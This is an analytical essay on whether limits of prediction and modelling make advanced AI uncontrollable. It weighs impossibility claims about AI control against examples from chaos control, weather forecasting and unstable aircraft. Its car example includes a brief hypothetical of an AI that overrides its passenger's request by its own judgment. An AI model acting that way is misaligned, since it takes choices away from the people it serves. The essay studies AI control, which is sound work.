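# Do the limits of modelling and prediction bound what engineering can do to control advanced AI?

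## What the claim says: predicting, controlling and guaranteeing

The control problem in artificial intelligence (AI) is the problem of keeping AI systems, including any that become more capable than people, within limits that people choose. Most researchers who work on it assume that it has a solution. A smaller group draws on logic, the theory of computation and physics to argue that no engineering method can guarantee control of a sufficiently advanced system.

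The general argument is that every model of a complicated system leaves something out or takes too long to compute, so prediction has limits that no ingenuity can remove. Since controlling a system requires a model of it, the argument goes, some outcomes, including disasters, are beyond what any method can rule out. Most of the dispute is about whether control needs a model and, if so, how good the model must be. In *Limits to the controllability of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, AI that can take on any task a person can), Karl von Wendt and Remmelt Ellen cite a theorem from control theory that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. They add that people cannot model a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability.

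### Advocates and critics

Von Wendt and Ellen summarise *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Yampolskiy concludes that people can make AI safer but never completely safe, and that anything less than complete safety is not enough when human survival is at stake. His argument concerns the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps rewriting and improving itself.

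A second source is a loose group that calls its field "Limits to Control", around Ellen, the philosopher Forrest Landry and the researcher Anders Sandberg. Landry gives the broadest version of the claim in a 2023 interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*. He says that keeping an AI safe would require knowing its inputs, modelling its inner workings, foreseeing its outputs, comparing those outputs with a standard of safety and blocking the bad ones. He holds that each of these tasks meets a barrier from mathematics, causation or quantum uncertainty, and that failing at any one of them means the AI cannot be kept safe. These barriers, though, are to doing each task completely and in every case, and it is disputed whether control requires that. Ellen emphasises size. *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable* argues that a finite set of hardware parts cannot fully measure, or keep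 modelling, its interactions with a more complex world outside.

Landry, Sandberg and Yampolskiy were the announced guests of Horizon Omega's *Limits to Control Workshop*, a three-day meeting in Louisville in June 2025 that Ellen helped to organise. The organisers treated sufficient control of AI as a hypothesis to investigate, and Sandberg's talk on theoretical limits was titled "Do any of them actually tell us anything?" In a project proposal, *Formalize the hashiness model of AGI uncontainability*, members of the group grant that nobody has yet proved, in mathematical notation and from empirically sound premises, that an AGI is uncontainable.

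Yampolskiy writes that computer scientists normally show that a problem does not belong to an unsolvable class before they spend resources on it, yet nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the AI control problem is solvable. He admits that the writers he finds on the uncontrollable side offer no proof or rigour either. He also quotes opposing arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who is not optimistic about the outcome, points out that calling control impossible generalises over every approach anyone will ever think of, and that a single counterexample would refute it. He also distinguishes between proving something impossible from stated axioms and reporting that "I can't see any way to do that". Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, regards early failures as weak evidence of a problem's difficulty, because clean algorithmic problems are usually either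 solved within ten years or proved impossible.

Von Wendt and Ellen ask anyone who claims that control is solvable for a constructive proof, ideally a working design. It is reasonable to ask this of a company about to switch on a superintelligence, much as regulators require a drug company to show that its product is safe. The lack of such a proof can justify holding a system back, but it is not evidence that control is impossible.

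### Prediction and control come apart

Prediction means saying in advance what a system will do, to a stated accuracy and over a stated time. Control is a different ability. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of relevant theorems, defines it without mentioning prediction: system A controls system B if A can influence B so as to achieve A's desired subset of states. In engineering, this means keeping the system's states within a chosen set, which may be broad. For example, a driver who keeps a car in its lane controls it without fixing its position to the centimetre.

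Astronomers can predict a solar eclipse to the minute decades ahead, but nobody can move it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with the sunrise: reaching a goal that would come about whatever anyone did is no sign of control. A thermostat, by contrast, controls without predicting. It measures the temperature of a room, compares the reading with a set point, switches the heating on or off, and repeats. This is feedback, which uses repeated measurement and correction in place of a complete plan, and it can hold a room near the set point all winter without a weather forecast. A clock is both predictable and controllable, since its owner knows what it will show at noon tomorrow and can set it to show something else. A storm that will form over a distant ocean next month is neither, since people can't usefully forecast it or steer it.

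The thermostat's designer must still know that the heater warms the room and that it can supply as much heat as the room loses on the coldest night. This knowledge is a simple model, consisting of the direction of an effect and a bound on the disturbance. The good regulator theorem does not require a more detailed one. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that the theorem concerns *optimal* regulators, and that a regulator can be good enough without being optimal. However, *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (2019) warns that feedback systems more complex than a thermostat can escape the control of even well-trained operators.

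Some authors define control to include prediction. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, defines complete control as the ability to predict an AI's actions fully and to ensure that it meets safety requirements in all possible scenarios. On that definition, any proof that an AI is unpredictable also proves that it cannot be completely controlled, but by the same standard nobody completely controls the temperature of a room. Remmelt Ellen, in *Limits to Control* (2025), starts from the same wording as Brcic and Yampolskiy, then adds that engineers who want to control a fully autonomous AI must detect, model and simulate its effects in order to correct them. This may be true of such machines, but it needs its own argument and cannot be established by definition. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do argue for this, or something close to it. They hold that predicting what an AI will do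 is a more fundamental problem than alignment (getting it to pursue the intended goals), and that it may be insoluble.

Prediction is still valuable when errors may be irreversible. A thermostat acts after the room has cooled a little, and the delay does no harm. But Brcic and Yampolskiy call an outcome catastrophic when no return to the desired states is possible, and feedback is useless after such an outcome. If the first serious error could be catastrophic, a controller has to predict it or keep the system far enough from danger that ordinary errors cannot cause a catastrophe. This gives weight to Yampolskiy's warning that humanity gets only one chance with a superintelligence.

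### How much a guarantee promises

A guarantee is a justified statement, under listed assumptions, that a failure cannot happen or that its probability stays below a stated bound. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of the first kind. A neural network looks at a picture and returns a number for its confidence that the picture shows a cat. Nothing in the training stops that number from rising above 1. If the programmer adds a last step that limits every output to the range from 0 to 1, no picture can produce an output outside that range. This guarantee still assumes that the hardware runs the program as written.

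A bounded probability is a weaker claim than an absolute guarantee, and the bound has to cover the whole period at stake. Ellen takes "long term" to mean forever in theory and hundreds of years in practice. A risk of 0.1 per cent a year, constant and independent from year to year, comes to about 26 per cent over three centuries. Good performance so far supports only a weaker claim still. Ten years without an accident is evidence that a lift is safe, but a guarantee about the next ten years also needs assumptions connecting them to the last ten.

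Yampolskiy's claim is about certainty. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a reconstruction of arguments from interviews, reports that he compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require the most complex software ever written to run without bugs for a hundred years or more. That overstates the requirement, since a bug does harm only if no safeguard catches it. In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy make the more measured claim that nobody can ever have a 100 per cent guarantee, because deductive systems have limits and nobody knows the axioms of the physical world. They hold that probabilistic guarantees are attainable, but leave open how strong a guarantee is enough. Engineers cannot be certain that a bridge or an aircraft is safe either. Yampolskiy's answer is that partial safety does not exist where the stakes are existential. But a one-in-two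 chance of disaster and a one-in-a-billion chance both fall short of certainty, and the main purpose of safety engineering is to reduce risk from the first level towards the second.

### Every system or this one, checking or building

Many of the theorems concern all programs at once. Melo and colleagues accept one that descends from Alan Turing's halting problem. It is undecidable whether an arbitrary AI will always satisfy a given test of its outputs, which means that no single procedure stops with the right answer for every AI. Someone may still be able to settle the question for a particular program. Yampolskiy himself grants that a tic-tac-toe program can be verified line by line and is "in every sense fully controllable".

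Engineers also choose which program to write. No general procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether its output ever exceeds 1, but the programmer who clipped the cat detector's output at 1 has built a program whose output never does. Melo and colleagues argue more generally that designers can combine a finite set of proven parts and operations into an unlimited number of systems that keep the proven property. But someone must first define exactly what counts as an acceptable output, which is itself a hard problem for human values.

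In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that this is not enough. He concedes that a verifier can certify one fixed system at one moment. But he argues that a general AI will modify itself, and that no algorithm can tell in every case whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change, so only a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving can keep its certificate. This theorem again rules out only a method that works for every system, so a designer could still forbid all changes that arrive without a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita says such schemes sacrifice generality, speed or exactness. The remaining disagreement is about how useful a restricted system can be, which computability theory does not settle. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and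 colleagues (2026) also argue from undecidability against full controllability, but they allow for what they call "soft controllability".

Proofs that something cannot be built are rarer. Yampolskiy offers one, but it covers only explicit control, one of four kinds. If a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop, a car under explicit control stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control it pulls over at the first safe place, and under aligned control it heads for a rest stop, guessing that the passenger needs a toilet. Under delegated control the AI does not wait for an order and may stop at a gym, because exercise would do the passenger good. Yampolskiy's proof is that a machine given the order "Disobey!" violates it whether it obeys or not, so no machine can obey every literal order. Brcic and Yampolskiy observe that the same proof rules out explicit control of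 people, and even self-control. Their catalogue lists the result as holding "under degenerate conditions". The proof does not rule out a machine that obeys every order except the self-contradictory ones. Von Wendt and Ellen say that implicit and aligned control trade control against safety and guarantee neither. A reader of their summary objected that they give no support for the assertion that nothing in between can work.

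### Where the limits come from

An impossibility result is a proof that no method of a defined kind can do a defined task in every case. Brcic and Yampolskiy sort these results into five classes by mechanism. One class, tradeoffs, covers conflicts between goals, such as Arrow's theorem that no voting rule can satisfy a short list of reasonable demands. This class bears more on what people should ask of an AI than on whether they can get it. The other results they list fit under four sources: logic, the amount of computing required, physical causation and finite evidence.

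Undecidability is a limit of logic. Other problems are limited by computing time, because a procedure would always find the answer but could need more time than anyone has. Melo and colleagues note that a tester could in principle run a network on every possible input, which takes 2^L runs for an input of L bits. Forty characters of plain text, at eight bits each, allow more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. Results about computing time often describe the worst case, which means that some instances are hard but typical ones may be easy.

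Some limits are physical. Sensors make errors, signals take time to arrive, and when two different inner states of a machine produce identical readings, no amount of data from those readings will tell them apart. Better instruments reduce some of these limits but don't remove them. A separate difficulty is that many different rules fit any finite record of behaviour. The "no free lunch" theorems make this precise by showing that every learning method performs equally well when averaged evenly over all possible problems, so a method that does better in practice does so because of its assumptions about which problems will come up.

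Some of these limits are more durable than others. A correct proof in logic is permanent, and can be disputed only on whether its premises describe the machine at hand. Many limits on how much computation a problem requires rest on conjectures. One of the most important was the Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999, until two papers refuted it in October 2026. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions with three parts each, and held that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs time exponential in n. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that an OpenAI model found an algorithm whose running time grows roughly as exp(n/√log n), which is more slowly than any exponential in n. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) estimates that hundreds if not thousands of published lower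 bounds relied on the hypothesis, and shows that a weaker conjecture from 1990, still plausible, can support the usual method of deriving such bounds. An argument that checking an AI would take too long could be overturned in the same way.

The refutation appears to have little practical effect. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), algorithms of the kind Anthropic published give no advantage on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables, and the observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms, far too few to write down a problem that large.

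## Chaotic systems: hard to forecast, possible to steer

A well-known physical limit on prediction comes from meteorology. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, Edward Lorenz (1963) studied simplified equations for a heated fluid. The equations contain no randomness, so the present state determines every later one. Lorenz showed that if such a system stays within bounds and never settles into repeating itself, small differences in its state do not stay small. Two states too alike for any instrument to distinguish can develop into quite different weather. Since every measurement contains some error, he concluded that an acceptable forecast of the distant future may well be impossible. Physicists call such systems chaotic.

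In a chaotic system, a small error grows roughly exponentially, doubling on average in a fixed time T, until the forecast is no better than a random guess. If the initial error is e and the forecast is useful until the error reaches E, the forecast lasts T × log₂(E/e). Halving e extends the forecast by T, however small e already was. If T is three days, instruments twice as accurate add three days of forecast, and instruments a thousand times as accurate add about a month.

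In a less famous result from the 1963 paper, Lorenz studied a class of equations in which friction removes energy and steady heating supplies it. He showed that every course the system can take ends up inside a bounded region and stays there. This guarantee holds even though nobody can forecast far ahead where in the region the system will be, and it assumes only that the equations are right.

### The two-week limit

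In 1963 Lorenz thought the limit on forecasting weather might be a few days or a few centuries, according to Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*. In *Climatic Predictability* (1975), he put it at a few weeks. By then meteorologists had run computer models of the atmosphere twice from slightly different starting states and found that large-scale errors double every two to four days. But the models were too coarse to represent small-scale motion. Lorenz estimated that errors at those scales reach full size within a fraction of a day and then spread to larger scales. After a day or so they produce large-scale errors of about one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind. These errors go on doubling every three days, and better observation of the large scales cannot remove them.

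This limit is stricter than exponential growth alone would impose. *The real butterfly effect* (Palmer, Döring and Seregin, 2014) argues that Lorenz used "butterfly effect" to mean a fixed time beyond which no forecast can reach, however small the initial error. Ordinary chaos has no such limit. The limit arises because small errors double faster than large ones. Errors in the position of a low-pressure system double in about three days, and errors in the clouds inside it double sooner, as Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* explains. Each further improvement in accuracy therefore extends the forecast by less. If halving the error once extended it by three days, halving it again by a day and a half, and so on, all possible improvements together would add less than six days.

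The two-week figure predates this argument. It comes from a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from a model in which errors doubled every five days. Modern simulations produce a similar limit. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?*, put the present limit of skilful forecasts at around ten days. They estimated that cutting the initial error to a tenth would add at most five days, even with a nearly perfect model. If errors doubled at a constant rate of once every three days, the same cut would add ten days.

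### What machine-learning forecasts have shown

Models trained on about forty years of past weather now outperform the best physics-based models on many measures of skill, using a tiny fraction of the computing power. Researchers disagree about whether they also show that the two-week limit is wrong. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) sets out the orthodox view that the limit applies to every model, whatever its design or training. Only slowly changing influences, such as sea surface temperature, remain predictable for longer.

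Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged that view with an experiment. They ran Google DeepMind's GraphCast model from 732 starting times in 2020 and compared each run with the actual weather. They then adjusted the starting state, by amounts no larger than typical errors in such data, until the run matched the record as closely as possible. This cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent. In a smaller set of runs, fitted over 32 days, some skill lasted for 33 days. No forecaster could have found these starting states at the time, because finding them requires a record of the weather being forecast. The experiment therefore bears on whether a good enough starting state exists, but not on whether anyone could measure it.

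Even that reading is now in doubt. When Vonich and Hakim fed the adjusted states to a different model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, the four-day forecast error fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. Some of the adjustment was evidently compensating for GraphCast's faults. In a follow-up paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting states unchanged and adjusted the model separately for each date, which improved the forecasts almost as much. They write that they cannot tell where meaningful correction ends and overfitting begins, and that their results make the earlier evidence for a longer natural limit less certain.

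These models also poorly reproduce the mechanism behind the limit, which is the rapid early growth of small-scale errors. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) found this in four models they tested in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather*. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the problem to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They ran four versions of Pangu-Weather, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Errors in the one-hour version grew much more like those in a physical model, but its forecasts were skilful for only 2.0 days, against 9.3 for the 24-hour version. They attribute the difference to a coarse model learning the average effect of the small motions without inheriting their errors.

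So we cannot yet use machine-learning models to determine how predictable the real atmosphere is. They do show that a model may forecast the large scales better because it omits detail, so we cannot conclude that a model will fail just because it leaves something out. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that the omission might help explain why these models do badly on unprecedented extremes, which are the events that matter most for safety.

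### Small corrections

The sensitivity that ruins long forecasts also gives small corrections a large effect. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) turned this into a method in *Controlling Chaos*. A chaotic system typically passes close to infinitely many repeating motions, but it never stays on any of them because they are unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point. An engineer picks the repeating motion that gives the best performance and waits until the system comes near it. The engineer then slightly changes an adjustable setting to put the system on a path to that motion, and makes another small correction whenever the system starts to drift off.

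Ott and colleagues showed that the method does not require the system's equations, because an experimenter can estimate everything necessary from a record of a single measured quantity. The wait before control begins is random, and it gets longer as the permitted corrections get smaller. Noise below a certain size does no harm, but occasional larger kicks throw the system back into chaos until it returns near the target. Ott and colleagues also pointed out that chaos can be an advantage, because an operator can use small changes to select any of a large number of motions and switch between them, whereas in a system with one stable rhythm small changes can alter that rhythm only slightly.

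Later in 1990 William Ditto, S. N. Rauseo and Mark Spano did this in a laboratory. They used a thin upright metal ribbon that softens in a magnetic field and buckles chaotically as the field oscillates. They had no equations for the ribbon, but by making small changes to the field they held it in a motion that repeated every cycle or every two cycles, and switched between the two at will. Within two years other groups had used related methods on an electronic circuit, a laser and a piece of rabbit heart. *Controlling chaos*, a later overview in Physics Today, describes chaos as an advantage in many situations.

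Space engineers had exploited the same sensitivity earlier and on a much larger scale. NASA launched the spacecraft ISEE-3 in 1978 to study the solar wind from an orbit around a point between the Earth and the Sun where their pulls balance. That orbit is unstable, and flight controllers kept the craft on it for more than three years with occasional small burns. In 1982 they decided to send it to a comet, although it had little fuel left. A body moving under the pulls of the Earth, Moon and Sun can follow a chaotic path, on which a slight push at the right moment greatly changes its later course. Using small manoeuvres and five passes by the Moon, the controllers sent ISEE-3 through the tail of comet Giacobini-Zinner in September 1985, making it the first spacecraft to visit a comet. They needed good forecasts as well as corrections, and forecasts in celestial mechanics are unusually good.

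### One system, forecast and then held

A one-line equation is enough to show both effects. The logistic map is a simple model of a population that breeds once a year:

x′ = r x (1 − x)

Here x is this year's population as a fraction of the largest possible one, x′ is next year's, and r is a growth rate. At r = 3.9 the map is chaotic. Suppose the true starting value is 0.2 and a forecaster measures it as 0.200001, an error of one millionth of the largest possible population.

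| Step | True value | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200000 | 0.200001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.56566 | 0.56563 | 0.00003 |
| 10 | 0.09797 | 0.09791 | 0.00006 |
| 15 | 0.2100 | 0.2084 | 0.0016 |
| 20 | 0.293 | 0.332 | 0.039 |
| 25 | 0.737 | 0.417 | 0.320 |

The error shrinks at some steps but grows by a factor of about 1.6 per step on average. By step 25 the forecast is useless. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately would delay this by only about 14 steps.

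Now suppose that someone can adjust r slightly each year and wants to hold the population steady. The map has a fixed point, a value that the map leaves unchanged, at x = 1 − 1/r, or about 0.744. The slope of the map there is 2 − r = −1.9, so without any adjustment a small deviation changes sign and nearly doubles at every step, and the population soon moves away from the fixed point.

Raising r by a small amount c raises the next value of x by about 0.19c, because x(1 − x) is 0.19 at the fixed point. If x is above the fixed point by d, the next value will differ from the fixed point by −1.9d + 0.19c. Setting c to 10d makes this difference zero. If r can change by at most 0.05 in either direction, the correction works once x is within 0.005 of the fixed point. The chaotic motion eventually brings x that close, typically after about a hundred steps.

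For example, suppose x is 0.747, which is 0.0034 above the target. Without correction, the deviation would exceed 0.1 after six steps. Raising r to 3.934 for one step brings the next value to 0.7435, within about 0.0001 of the target, so the next correction is far smaller.

The measurements don't have to be very accurate. An error of 0.001 in measuring x leaves the next value off by about 0.0019, which is well inside the range where the correction works. Measuring x to the nearest 0.001 at every step therefore makes it possible to hold the population near 0.744 indefinitely, provided that the map stays the same and no large disturbance arrives. A forecast based on a single measurement of the same accuracy will be badly wrong after about ten steps.

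### What the method needs

In the example, the controller's model consists of three numbers: the position of the fixed point, the slope of the map there, and the effect of r. It doesn't describe the rest of the map. A local model like this is enough once the system is near its target, but according to course notes from Caltech, wider knowledge of the chaotic motion can shorten the wait for the system to get there.

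Measurements must arrive in time. A controller who learns the value of x one step late faces a deviation that has already grown by a factor of 1.9. Control theory gives a minimum rate at which information must reach the controller of any unstable system. The controller also needs an actuator, a means of acting on the system that affects the deviation. If changing r had no effect on x near the fixed point, the controller could not use r to correct the deviation, even with perfect knowledge of x.

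The target has to be a state that the system could already stay in. At r = 3.9, a population of 0.744 reproduces itself, so holding it there takes only tiny corrections to r. Holding the population at 0.6 would require r = 2.5, a change 28 times the permitted 0.05. Small corrections can select among the motions that a system already has, but they cannot make it do whatever the operator wants.

### Steering the weather

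The atmosphere is a hard test of how far this scales. In 2002 the meteorologist Ross Hoffman proposed that people might one day exploit its sensitivity to control it with small, precisely chosen disturbances. Hoffman and colleagues later calculated changes to the starting state of a simulated hurricane that would shift its track. The changes extended over a large volume of air, and no existing device could make them.

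Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun tested the idea in 2022 on three equations from Lorenz's 1963 paper. The solutions trace a shape like a butterfly's two wings. One run of the equations stood for nature. The simulated controller had only inaccurate observations of this run. It made a set of forecasts and nudged the run when they showed it about to cross to the other wing. This kept the run on the chosen wing. With longer-range forecasts, nudges smaller than 3 per cent of the observation error were enough. In 2023 Sun, Miyoshi and Serge Richard used a similar scheme to reduce the number of extreme events in a model with 40 variables arranged around a circle of latitude.

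These studies show that control can work with inaccurate observations, and that a forecast of limited length reduces the effort it takes. They do not show that control would work on real weather. A global forecasting model has many millions of variables, and the experimenters could change their simulated system directly, whereas a real operator would have to move air. Of the things needed to control the logistic map, meteorologists have a fair model and frequent measurements of the atmosphere but no adequate actuator.

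### Landgrebe and Smith

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system. They claim that no one can model such a system mathematically in a form that a computer could run. They conclude that human-level AI is impossible and that an uncontrollable AI will never arise. University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe* (2022) reports their view that engineers cannot build a machine to rival even a crow's cognitive performance. Smith described the convincing outputs of the language model GPT-3 as "clever parlor tricks".

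Chaos is one of seven features they attribute to complex systems. Others include changing parts and boundaries, a steady supply of energy that keeps the system from settling down, and behaviour that depends on context. In a review on Philosophie.ch, the philosopher Jonathan Simon separates two arguments. One is that intelligent beings cope with complex surroundings such as the weather or the stock market, and that a machine could do so only with an adequate model of them. Simon replies that people don't cope with hurricanes very well, and that imperfect computer models are the best help they have. If such models are enough for coping, a machine can use them too.

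The other argument is that a machine would have to emulate the brain. Simon distinguishes copying one particular system from building another of the same type. Nobody can predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but meteorologists can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, being unable to duplicate one person's brain would not rule out building a different machine with human-level intelligence.

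Results since 2022 have gone against the book's forecast. Weather is a standard example of a complex system, and programs trained on past data now forecast it better than physics-based models on many measures. In mathematics, an AI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Smith allowed that machine learning can outperform people in confined settings with complete rules. A defender of the book could count mathematics as such a setting, but not the weather. Neither achievement is human-level ability at everything, so the claim that no machine will ever have that ability has not been disproved. But the claim is now a poor reason to expect that AI will stay controllable. An AI could be hard to control without matching people at everything, just as a hurricane is beyond anyone's control without having any intelligence.

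Ellen and Landry start from much the same premise and reach the opposite conclusion, that people will be able to build advanced AI but not control it. Landgrebe and Smith compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine, and Yampolskiy makes the same comparison for permanent control. The premise alone supports neither conclusion. Landgrebe and Smith have to assume that building an intelligence requires a model of one, yet engineers train neural networks without such a model. Ellen and Landry have to assume that control requires a detailed model of everything the system might do. The metal ribbon is a counterexample to that general rule, but a limited one, because the experimenters knew which motion they wanted, could measure the ribbon in time, and could influence it with a magnet.

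## An unstable aircraft: limits on control that a better forecast does not remove

The experimenters who steered the metal ribbon held it where they wanted with almost no model of it. The X-29 research aircraft was barely controllable even though its engineers could model it well, because it diverged from steady flight nearly as fast as its controls could respond.

Grumman built two X-29s for the US military research agency DARPA, and NASA and the US Air Force flew them 374 times between 1984 and 1992. In a conventional aircraft, lift acts behind the centre of gravity, so when a gust raises the nose, the extra lift pushes it back down. In the X-29, lift acted ahead of the centre of gravity, so the extra lift pushed the nose up further. The designers accepted this because a stable aircraft needs a tail that presses downwards, which adds weight and wastes lift. They wanted only mild instability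 at supersonic speeds. But the point where lift acts moves forward when an aircraft slows below the speed of sound, so the X-29 became severely unstable at subsonic speeds.

At worst, the X-29 had an unstable mode of 6 radians per second, meaning that a small pitch error grew as e^(6t), with t in seconds, and doubled every 0.12 seconds. In his 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable*, the control engineer Gunter Stein compared flying such an aircraft by hand to balancing a one-foot stick on a palm. A NASA historian told CNN that the X-29 was unflyable without a computer that corrected its path 40 times a second. The foreword to *Sweeping Forward* (2015), NASA's history of the programme, mentions letters from technical experts who advised against flying the aircraft.

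### Bode's integral

Feedback changes how strongly a disturbance affects a system, and by different amounts at different frequencies. Engineers measure this with the sensitivity |S(ω)|, the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance at frequency ω. Where |S| is below 1, feedback suppresses the disturbance. Where it is above 1, feedback makes it worse. The engineer Hendrik Bode found that the two are tied together:

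∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = π × (sum of the unstable growth rates)

For a stable system the right-hand side is zero, so suppression at some frequencies requires an equal amount of amplification at others, on a logarithmic scale. For an unstable system it is positive, so amplification must exceed suppression. The published text of the lecture (Stein, 2003) calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move it but not get rid of it. The equation assumes a linear system with one input and one output, whose response falls off quickly enough at high frequencies. Under those assumptions it holds for every controller that stabilises the system, even if the designer knows the aircraft exactly.

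A designer cannot make the amplification harmless by spreading it thinly over an infinite range of frequencies, because real hardware limits the range. Above some frequency, which Stein calls the available bandwidth, actuators lag, the airframe bends and nobody can rely on the loop to respond as designed. He put this limit at 40 radians per second for the X-29.

The peak amplification is then lowest when the controller amplifies disturbances by the same factor M at every frequency up to 40 radians per second and has no effect above that. The integral becomes 40 × ln M = 6π, so M = exp(6π/40), or about 1.6. Stein's figure is slightly higher, about 1.75, because he also required good suppression of disturbances below 3 radians per second.

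The peak depends steeply on the bandwidth. For an unstable mode of 6 radians per second, the same formula gives:

| Usable bandwidth (radians per second) | Where the figure comes from | Smallest possible peak |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Stein's rule of thumb, ten times the unstable rate | 1.4 |
| 40 | The X-29 | 1.6 |
| 20 | The slowest part of the X-29's actuators | 2.6 |
| 10 to 15 | A person | 6.6 to 3.5 |

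A better model does not make an actuator faster, but it can help indirectly, because uncertainty about how the structure and the air behave at high frequencies also limits the bandwidth.

### What the instability cost

A control loop needs some reserve in case the aircraft differs from its design. One measure of this reserve is the phase margin, the extra lag the loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. US military specifications required 45 degrees, but Stein's idealised design could reach at most 35. In a NASA model of the X-29 at nine-tenths of the speed of sound, 35 degrees corresponds to about 43 milliseconds of extra delay, and 45 degrees to 55 milliseconds.

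Several design teams had failed to find a controller that met the specification and had argued over why. Stein points out that they could have learned at the start, from a short calculation with Bode's integral, that the case was marginal. The aircraft flew because the authorities relaxed the requirement. The margins engineers then measured in flight were close to those he had calculated. NASA (2021) judged that the control system gave adequate artificial stability and good handling, and the test programme ended without an accident.

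Grauer's later *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* independently checks Stein's numbers by applying his analysis to detailed NASA models of the X-29. The integral held to every decimal place shown, and 40 radians per second was a fair value for the bandwidth, but Stein had explained that value wrongly. The limit came from the actuators together with the control program, in which a compensating element had raised the usable bandwidth from about 25 to 40 radians per second. Stein had blamed the bending of the fuselage and the computer's sampling rate, but the fuselage began to bend at about 70 radians per second, and the computer was fast enough.

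So the available bandwidth was partly a design choice, though Stein had treated it as fixed by the hardware. A forecast based on the actuators' 20 radians per second during early design would have been too pessimistic. Grauer also applied the method to NASA's X-59, a newer supersonic aircraft about half as unstable, and concluded that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set design limits. If engineers with full documentation of an aircraft can misjudge its available bandwidth, a bandwidth guessed for a human institution deserves little confidence.

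### When the controls reach their limits

Bode's integral describes small disturbances. Control of large ones is also limited by the maximum force and speed of the actuators. Suppose a deviation x grows at 6x per second and the controls can push back by at most U per second. Once x exceeds U/6, it grows faster than the controls can reduce it, even if x is known perfectly. An unstable system with limited controls can therefore recover only from states within a certain region.

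Saab's Gripen fighter diverged about half as fast as the X-29, but a prototype crashed on landing in February 1989 because its control surfaces could not move as fast as the control program commanded. A redesigned version crashed in 1993 for similar reasons, and a further redesign succeeded.

Stein's other example is the Chernobyl reactor. At low power, more steam in the reactor strengthened the reaction, which made more steam. In the final seconds the automatic controls drove in the available control rods at full speed, but power still rose to an estimated hundred times the reactor's rated capacity. Stein estimates the growth rate at 1.5 to 2 radians per second, equivalent to balancing a ten-foot stick. That rate is much slower than the X-29's but was still too fast for the rods. The operators had earlier switched off automatic shutdown circuits that, in his view, would have saved the plant.

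### How much information a controller needs

A controller must also receive information about errors fast enough. Suppose a system triples any deviation at each step, and measurements place the deviation only within an interval of width 1. One step later the interval is 3 wide. One bit of information per step can identify which half of the interval contains the deviation, which leaves a width of 1.5, so the uncertainty keeps growing. Two bits per step can identify the correct quarter, which leaves 0.75, so the uncertainty shrinks.

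The data-rate theorem generalises this to any linear system with several modes, each of which multiplies its own deviation by λ at every step. Stabilisation is possible if and only if the channel to the controller carries R bits per step, where

R > sum of log₂|λ| over the modes with |λ| ≥ 1

*Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels* (Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg, 2003) credits this form to Nair and Evans. In a system with multipliers 3, 1.5 and 0.5, the mode with multiplier 0.5 is stable and adds nothing to the required data rate. The other two need 1.58 + 0.58, or about 2.2 bits per step. Two bits per step are therefore too few to stabilize the system and three are enough, whatever the controller's computing power.

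The required data rate can be very low. Stabilizing the X-29's worst mode takes 6/ln 2, or about 8.7, bits per second, while a single 8-bit sensor reading 40 times a second supplies 320. The aircraft was hard to fly because of lag, even though it had ample information. An overseer could likewise receive far more data than the data-rate theorem requires and still react too late.

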